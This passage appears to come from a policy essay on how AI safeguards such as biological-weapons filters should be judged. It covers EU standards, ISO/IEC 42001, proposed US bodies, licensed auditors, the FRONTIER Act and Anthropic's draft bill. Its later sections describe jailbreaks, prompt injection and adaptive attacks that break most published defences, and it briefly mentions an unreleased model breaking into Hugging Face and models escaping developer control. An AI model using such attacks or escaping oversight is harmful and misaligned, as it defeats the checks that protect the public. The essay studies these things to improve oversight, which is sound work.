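The EU can turn a standard into something close to law. The European Commission first requests one from the European standards organisations. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission made its request for the AI Act in May 2023, covering ten subjects including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

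CEN and CENELEC draft AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to its working groups. Many of these experts work for companies that will have to follow the standards, though the companies have no vote of their own. When a draft is ready, the national bodies collect public comments on it and vote. The working group then revises the text, and normally a second, formal vote follows.

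The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the request. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. The law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company may also ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but this is usually more work and less certain.

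JTC 21 missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts which did well in the first vote could skip the second, and aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, reached public comment the same month. Even a standard published on time creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, and the Commission had not cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act when it proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025.

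The delay came in a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the Commission's first version, the rules for high-risk systems would have applied only after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. A late standards committee could therefore have delayed the rules until those dates. The final version fixes the dates, so the rules will apply whether or not JTC 21 has finished.

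None of this yet covers the biological-weapons filter, because the Commission's request concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The most advanced general-purpose models come under the Code of Practice, though the Act also allows for harmonised standards on them. Following a harmonised standard, unlike following the Code, would create a presumption of compliance. But if the standard's drafters copied the Code's phrase "sufficiently robust" without defining it, a company with a weak filter could claim that presumption, and officials would find it harder to object than they do now.

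### Certifying a process or setting a level

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would not help those officials much either. Published by two international standards bodies in December 2023, it describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, choose controls and correct faults. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had this certification.

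Clause 8.3 bears most directly on whether a mitigation works. It requires an organisation to carry out its plan for treating AI risks and to verify that the plan is effective. If a treatment proves ineffective, the organisation must review it and update the plan. It must also keep records of the results.

Suppose the company's filter blocks all 300 requests in its own fixed test, but attackers who know how the filter works could break it in six hours, about as long as the AI Security Institute needed with one ChatGPT model. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the company to commission an adaptive attack. If the company has run only the fixed test, an auditor could still find that it complied with the clause, because it had a plan, verified the filter against a criterion it had chosen, and kept the results.

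Suppose the company does commission one and learns about the six hours. If its own criteria treat that as a failure, it has to review the filter and update its plan. It might add monitoring or retrain the filter. But under clause 6.1.3, designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk, so they could also decide that six hours is good enough. The auditor would check that they had made and recorded the decision. An auditor can use clause 8.3 to catch a company that ignores its own bad results, but not to reject the filter.

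ISO wrote the standard for hospitals and banks as well as AI developers, and no single attack time would suit all of them. A company that manages its risks in an orderly way is also more likely to notice a broken filter. But a customer or regulator would be wrong to treat the certificate as evidence that the filter works.

A performance standard would be closer to the safe rating. It might require that four attackers with stated skills, who know the filter's design, fail to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours. The filter that lasted six hours would fail, whatever the company's managers thought of the remaining risk.

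Writing such a clause is much harder than writing clause 8.3. Two equally qualified teams testing the same filter would have to get roughly the same result, which is hard while the field has no agreed way to judge biological safeguards. The committee would also have to choose the 100-hour figure, which partly determines how much risk the public bears. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, describe significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should. An initiative called Appia is working on part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it will translate international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. If those criteria include minimum results for safeguards, they could fill the gap in clause 8.3.

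### Hassabis's proposal for an American standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new federally overseen body that would test models itself. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a partnership modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire excellent engineers and pay for a great deal of computing. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

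The body would choose benchmarks to determine which models count as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model from any country would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. It would initially write them with the developers and later write its own, keeping those secret so that nobody could train on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

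The secret tests and quarterly updates are attractive. But the essay does not define what counts as a pass, and most of the risk tests it lists measure what a model can do rather than whether its filter withstands attack. Thirty days is a short time to test a filter. Five people attacking it full time could put in about 800 hours in that time, roughly a quarter of what participants spent on Anthropic's first bounty for a universal jailbreak.

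The proposal was popular with people who seldom agree. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark calling it "excellent" and reports praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI and from Elon Musk. Hassabis hoped the body could start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA. According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), the SEC came up because it is the only agency that federal law explicitly allows to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations.

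### Where FINRA gets its authority

FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and for almost all of them that means FINRA. FINRA can fine or suspend brokers who break its rules, or ban them from the industry. These penalties work because a firm would lose most of its business if its membership ended.

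The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, hears brokers' appeals against FINRA's penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully exercise that much government power unsupervised. A private AI body with a legal power to block releases might face the same objection if no agency could overrule it.

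FINRA mostly polices how firms behave and has little involvement in approving new investment products, as Politico pointed out in reporting summarised by The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. The proposed AI body's main job, by contrast, would be to review each new model before release. FINRA is therefore a useful precedent for giving a private organisation authority over its members, but it offers little guidance on how to judge whether a filter works.

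| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first, later anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
| Federal supervision | SEC | Yes | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not announced |
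| Approval before release | Rarely | Its main function | Would support outside testing, with its own role undecided |

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies then went ahead with a body that lacks the two features that give FINRA its force. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight.

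Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of The Information's reporting and links the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

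Zuckerberg also spoke to President Trump about the proposed regulator in August. One Politico source said Zuckerberg opposed the plan, while another said he did not ask Trump to change his position and asked only that anyone appointed to the body share the president's preference for light regulation. Meta declined to comment. In public, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. That argument applies to any evidentiary threshold strict enough to stop a release, whoever sets it. The Next Web notes that no public analysis compares the drawbacks of a month's delay with its benefits.

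David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, proposed an even lighter approach based on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. Parents use these ratings to learn what is in a film, then decide whether their children can watch it. This is a strange model for biological risk because the risk falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision.

The new authority would reportedly support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and certify independent auditors. Spelling out the commitments could matter a great deal, because they use phrases such as "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins" that each company now interprets for itself. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that an adequate filter must withstand a given kind of attacker for a given number of hours,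 they would set an evidentiary threshold for three of the most important developers.

The working group had not decided who the authority's members would be or whether it should run safety tests itself. The federal testing centre at NIST already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted additional tests. The authority would define which models need evaluation, and the group expected the first round to exclude Meta and many open-source developers. Meta, which helped defeat the version with federal oversight, would therefore also be exempt from this one, which has no such oversight, at least for a while.

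The body was still being planned as of the latest reports, from late September 2026. Its name was tentative, and its founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were considering well-known people to run it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached some of them. Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. OpenAI, at least, seems committed to the general idea, since it has promised to build a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support".

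Without compulsory membership or a supervisor, the authority's main sanction would probably be publicity. Suppose it required 100 hours of resistance and a member's new model lasted 60. The member could delay the release, persuade the others to lower the standard, or leave. FINRA's members cannot leave if they want to stay in business, and they need the SEC's agreement to change most of its rules.

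### Industry capture

Capture happens when an organisation that should restrain an industry comes to serve it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute "is over who writes them". Large companies could protect themselves from the public by writing standards that are too weak, or from competitors by writing standards that are too expensive to meet. A requirement for 3,000 hours of expert red-teaming, for example, would cost Google little but might stop a start-up from releasing anything.

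Hassabis's version would exempt models below the frontier, which answers much of the complaint about start-ups. The exemption does less for an open-source developer at the frontier, whose users can remove a filter from their own copy of the model. A standard based on how long the filter lasts would almost automatically rule out such a model. That might be right if the model is dangerous enough, but a decision to exclude competitors' way of doing business is more credible when those competitors have a say in it.

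FINRA's record gives some support to the charge of leniency. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk firms that way, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG works for law firms that bring securities cases, so it may have been readier than FINRA to find fault. FINRA has compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, and an AI authority with neither would have less protection against pressure to be lenient.

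Credit ratings are a more worrying comparison. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the banks' own bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this the closest analogy to companies that fund their own evaluators. They note that FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, though people still worry that the public governors' interests can shift.

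The case for an industry body begins with the companies' expertise and money. Most of the people who can break a modern filter, or recognise a weak test of one, work for AI companies, and a committee that excluded them would write a worse standard. The companies can also pay for more testing than NIST's small centre can. And they have some interest in each other's safety, because a disaster at one could lead to harsh laws for all of them. American nuclear operators reasoned this way after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its grades affect their insurance premiums. But a government regulator with the power to close reactors backed up the institute from the beginning.

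The White House would not support a federal regulator, so for now American developers can have a voluntary common standard or none. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called Hassabis's offer "obviously self-serving" but argued that governments could build on it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also understood the pragmatic argument, but wanted a precise plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies meet them. In his essay, Hassabis says only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective, and does not say who would decide that.

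Under the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, only neutral funders would pay the people who define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This is a better design than the one the three companies are reported to be planning, because the firms whose filters are being tested would not pay the people who set the threshold. Its weakness is that a foundation or a government would have to provide the neutral money every year, and the American government spends little even on its own testing centre.

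Their advice about certification has a drawback, though. Because the science of testing is immature and models change quickly, they would certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model's score on a particular day. A certificate for a process has the same limitation as clause 8.3. Continuous monitoring could partly make up for this if the standard specified what the company must do when monitoring shows the filter failing, and how soon.

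## The case for licensed independent assessors

Even when a standard is precise, someone has to check whether a given mitigation meets it. In financial reporting, outside accountants do this. They read records that investors never see and sign an opinion on them, and they can lose their licence to practise if they sign carelessly. Under several American proposals for AI safety, a specialist firm, often called an independent verification organisation, would similarly examine a developer's mitigations and sign a verdict.

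A licensed firm could read the logs of attacks on a company's biological-weapons filter, switch the filter off to see how the model answers without it, and question the engineers who built it, all without publishing anything useful to an attacker. A team that tests five companies' filters in a year also learns which tricks get past most of them, while each company's staff mainly see attacks on their own. Because a named person signs the report, that person has a reason to ask for another week of testing when the evidence looks weak.

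In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies cannot earn trust just by publishing more, because many of the details that matter should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. Private auditors would also spare the public from relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and would probably get more work if audits became normal, but their point about confidential evidence still seems right.

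### Who decides what "adequate" means

Unless someone else has stated a threshold precisely, assessors have to set it themselves. The testers who rate a safe TL-30 have a stopwatch and a rule, so two teams should reach the same verdict. Suppose a law says only that a biological filter must be "adequate". One firm of assessors takes this to mean 100 hours of resistance to expert attack, and another takes it to mean 40. Neither has done anything improper, but a filter that lasts 60 hours fails with the first firm and passes with the second, so in practice the firm the company hires sets the threshold.

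Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company picked beforehand. That makes sense, since a company will tend to pick criteria it can meet. But an auditor that chooses the threshold as well as the test also decides how much risk the public bears, and it has no mandate to do that.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

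Even a precise pass mark means little if the assessor saw only what the company wanted to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A high level does not mean the company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The company gives the auditor access to several versions of the model and a limited set of internal documents, and lets the auditor switch safety classifiers on and off. This access is enough to find basic filter failures and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. The auditor still takes most of the company's statements at face value, so they could miss a gap between its documents and its practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among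 the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The company provides samples of its training and testing logs, past decisions and incident records, and lets the auditor remove and examine every mitigation. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments and checks that the model under test is the one customers use. An audit of the biological filter could catch a company that reported only its best results or tested a stricter filter than it released. It would probably not catch a determined fraud, because the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone and that the samples are typical.

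AAL-3 removes most of that trust. The lead auditor stays for several years, has full access to the models' internals, and can look into any system or decision. Automated monitoring detects changes that would invalidate earlier findings, and someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company may use every opportunity to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, check computing hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

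| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

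Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the costs are very uncertain.

The levels also address a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about what they examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might show that the filter on the public product is strong and miss a version for vetted customers that runs without the filter. Or the company might relax the filter's settings a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when any assumption stops being true.

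An assurance level specifies how thorough an assessment was, which is only part of an evidentiary threshold. An AAL-2 audit could establish with little doubt that a filter withstands skilled attackers for six hours, but someone would still have to decide whether six hours is enough.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would split that decision between a government official and licensed assessors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with four co-sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

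The official is an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, minimum requirements for assessments, and conditions for licensing assessors. To apply for a licence, a firm must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary may license the firm only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

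Only "very large" developers would have to hire a licensed assessor. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over the previous three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Companies above lower financial limits would need only a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The licensed assessor would have the more important job of judging whether a developer's framework, monitoring and mitigations are good enough, including for models that only its staff use. OpenAI's model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an assessor with this job could have asked why nobody was monitoring it.

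Assessors would report at least every six months to the developer and the government simultaneously, which would make it harder for the developer to get a bad finding softened before the government sees it. The lead partner would have to certify by signature that the report is accurate, that the firm was qualified, and that it had no conflict of interest. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the assessor would have another week to judge whether they are adequate. The public would get a redacted version of the report. If new information invalidates a favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to report it. This seven-day rule would work well for a biological filter, because a universal jailbreak can suddenly make a sound verdict wrong.

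Assessors must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and assessors must consider the probability and size of both. The scheme depends heavily on this definition, which is close to the L/(L + B) rule but gives no figures for L or B.

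Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $100 billion and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. An assessor who only compares expected values would pass the model as long as its chance of causing the pandemic is below 1%. Wasil and colleagues gave an example limit for biological weapons of 1 in 100,000, which is a thousand times stricter. Unlike a fixed limit T, the bill's test would also allow a more useful model a higher chance of catastrophe, even if the people who benefited were not the people at risk.

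The Under Secretary could make the definition more precise in the rules on assessments, for example by requiring a minimum number of hours of resistance to attack. Otherwise each assessor would define the details in its own plan, and an official who approved two plans with different pass marks would have approved two thresholds. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises it for setting one public standard while letting competing assessors improve their methods. Competition could be useful, since a firm that invents a better attack puts pressure on the others to adopt it. But if assessors interpret "acceptable" differently, they would not be applying the same standard in practice.

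Much of this could change without a new law. The Under Secretary must review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and can update them by regulation. Regulations would also define which changes to a model count as a "substantial modification". But the Under Secretary could only raise the limits that decide who is covered, not lower them. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

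The bill does not require a favourable verdict from the assessor before a developer releases a model. The regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances, and the developer would have to publish the findings, but the bill's only express power to stop a model is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

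The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection is practical, because no firm could pay for a pandemic out of its fees, and few would apply for a licence if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it would leave fear of losing their licence or reputation as assessors' main incentive to be careful.

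### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that leading developers hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company then sent a few congressional offices a draft bill based on its proposals, and Politico published the draft on October 16.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays these details from Politico).

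Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe uses the same numbers, and its emergency orders also require an imminent risk. The two bills differ much more over who has to prove the danger and whether the model stays available in the meantime.

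| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may assess | Firms with a Commerce Department licence | Firms that certify themselves and register |
| Who can tighten the rules for assessors | Commerce Department | Congress |
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| During the dispute | A provisional order can stop the model for up to 45 days | The model stays available unless the court acts |
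| Role of the courts | Can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators |

### How the burden of proof moves the threshold

Suppose the law allows a filter to let through no more than 1% of dangerous requests, and requires whoever has the burden of proof to prove its case with 95% confidence. Testers send the filter 50 dangerous requests, and two get through. The company can't prove the true rate is below 1%, since 4% got through in the test. But the government can't prove the rate is above 1% either, because a filter with a failure rate of exactly 1% would let two or more of 50 requests through about 9% of the time.

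With the same evidence, limit and confidence level, a model can be kept off the market if the developer has the burden of proof, or allowed if the government has it. Moving the burden therefore changes the evidentiary threshold even if the number in the law stays the same. This matters most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model.

The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to test. A company that must prove its filter works has a reason to pay for another thousand tests. If the government must prove that the filter fails, each extra test can only help the government, so the company would do better to run few tests and keep them simple. The government would have to find the evidence itself, mostly inside a company it does not control.

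The FRONTIER Act divides the burden of proof between the developer and the government. An assessor who lacks evidence that a filter is adequate should not call it adequate, so doubt counts against the developer in the six-monthly reports. But to stop the model, the Secretary has to find an imminent catastrophic risk and, if the developer asks for a hearing, show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A filter could therefore fail its assessment and stay in use because nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent.

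"Imminent" is an awkward test for biological risks in either bill. In simulations by Clymer and colleagues, risk passed their limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. A developer's lawyer could argue in the first month, which would be the best time to act, that no catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent" to include "impending" risks, which gives the Secretary some grounds to disagree.

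Anthropic's draft puts the burden of stopping a model much more firmly on the government. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

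A serious argument for making the government prove its case is that the power to halt a company's main product can be abused. An official could use it to punish a company that had annoyed the administration. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended Anthropic's draft bill on these grounds but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws, partly to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces these remarks and replies that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator the developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

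Mowshowitz has the better argument where the harm is irreversible. A mistaken 45-day suspension could cost a developer a great deal of money, but the developer can recover, and courts and Congress can examine the order later. A provisional order that expires automatically protects companies reasonably well against abuse without requiring the government to win a trial first.

### Too few assessors and the search for a lenient one

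In Hashim's article, Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A company could get a weak filter approved by shopping around, without bribing anyone. Suppose evaluators' methods differ enough that the filter has a one-in-five chance of passing with any given evaluator. A company that quietly approaches five evaluators before hiring one has about a 67% chance of finding one that will pass the filter.

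Licensing excludes the worst assessors, but a developer can still choose the most lenient of the rest. The FRONTIER Act lets developers pick their own assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to make it harder to shop for a lenient one. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors," like the body that oversees American accounting firms, that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The industry's planned Standards Authority would also certify auditors, but its founders are companies that those auditors would examine.

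Fathom relies on the government's power to revoke the licence of an assessor whose assessments prove wrong in practice. For catastrophic risks, it could take far too long to find out that they are wrong. If a lenient assessor's clients together ran a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, the assessor would have a 99% chance of going ten years without one, with a record that looked as good as a strict competitor's.

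There may also be too few firms to choose from. Brundage and colleagues found in late 2025 that only a few evaluators got more access than ordinary users, and that assessments of mitigations were comparatively rare. At least for the largest companies, money is probably less of an obstacle than finding people who can break a modern filter. An audit costing $5 million a year would total $15 million over three years, or 0.15% of the $10 billion a developer must spend on AI in that time to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act.

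To account for the shortage of assessors, the bill would delay a developer's duty to hire one. The duty would begin up to a year after the first licensed firm has the capacity to take on work, and would never begin if no such firm appeared. Assessors could subcontract specialised parts of the job, such as biology, and Congress's audit office would report every year on how many firms existed and how independent they were.

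The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, but the EU does not license them. The Code expects evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing, experience in evaluating models, and proper protection for confidential information. The developer looks for evaluators and decides whether they qualify, although the AI Office can question the choice later. With licensing, officials would make that judgement, and they could make it once for each firm instead of once for every model.

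The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, doubts that outside assessment works by default. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still very hard to build. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, sets out eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

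A similar law for biological filters might cover only the public chat product. Companies would then have a valid certificate from a qualified expert, and an official might be less likely to ask about the version for trusted customers than if there had been no audit.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, which could expose lenient assessors before a disaster happens. If officials regularly had a second firm attack filters that the first had approved, and chose the filters at random, a company would gain much less from choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose the first firm had certified that a filter would withstand 100 hours of attack and the second broke it in six. The Under Secretary could then ask whether the first firm should keep its licence.

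## The case for researchers and peer review

Under the FRONTIER Act, a second firm would attack a certified filter only if an official ordered it to. Researchers don't need an order, since anyone who can use a product can test its developer's claims and publish the result without the developer's approval.

Researchers also have different incentives from a company's employees. An engineer who finds a hole in the company's biological-weapons filter may delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for months. A doctoral student who finds the same hole can publish a paper about it, and the paper is more significant if the filter was widely trusted.

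Outside researchers also outnumber the company's own team. Suppose the filter has a flaw that any one team has a 10% chance of finding. The company's team will probably miss it, but if 20 outside teams try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 88%. Real teams read the same papers and try similar attacks, so the true figure would be lower. Still, one successful attack is enough to reveal the flaw, and others can rerun it, so nobody has to trust the credentials of the team that found it.

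This argument supports letting researchers decide what evidence counts, such as which attacks a filter must be tested against, but it gives them no more say than anyone else in how much risk the public should bear.

### Published defences that failed

The main evidence for this argument comes from image recognition. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a system mislabel it, and many of them published "defences", their word for mitigations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, February 2018) retested nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Six failed completely and one failed partly under the conditions each paper had set. One of the other two still classified 47% of the attacked images correctly, and the retest did not invalidate the claims made for it.

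Peer reviewers had approved all nine papers, but open criticism exposed the errors before the conference met. Referees mostly read a paper and judge whether its evidence looks sufficient, whereas Athalye and colleagues rebuilt the defences and attacked them. The case for researchers as critics is therefore much stronger than the case for peer review.

Athalye and colleagues also describe an asymmetry between critics, who need only one attack that works, and defenders, who have to show that no attack can. A single successful attack would refute the claim that the biological filter works, but 300 blocked requests are not enough to prove it.

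A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidance based on these failures. An author should first state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, except for a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to replace and that attackers cannot extract. The author should then try as hard as possible to break the defence with attacks designed for it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who do not adapt "of very limited utility".

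The guidance also limits what critics can claim. Someone who breaks a defence using abilities that its threat model ruled out has learned something useful but has not refuted the original claim. Carlini and colleagues put the guidance online as a living document and invited other researchers to improve it. Maintaining a standard of evidence this way takes few resources, but following the guidance was voluntary.

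Researchers can also misapply a standard. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence only appears to work, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that it became common to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence that a defence works, which it is not. The evidentiary threshold therefore dropped without anyone deciding to lower it.

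When the field moved on to language models, much of it stopped testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some targeted jailbreaks and others targeted prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against adaptive attackers, the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12, and for one it went from a reported 2% to 96%. Two others let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71% of the time.

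Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%. If a threshold had required only automated testing, evaluators would have missed almost a third of those failures.

Nasr and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they broke is a Google product. This suggests that people at AI companies can criticise AI safeguards, though publishing a paper about 12 defences is easier than delaying a launch by their own employer.

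These results are less informative about how long a defence would last, which the safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and they accept that filters can block unsophisticated attackers.

They also judge that adaptive testing of language-model defences was worse than the field's practice a decade earlier. The lesson had been in print throughout. Researchers can evidently work out a good threshold, but someone has to make authors meet it. The obvious candidates are the conferences that decide whose work gets published.

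### What the conferences require

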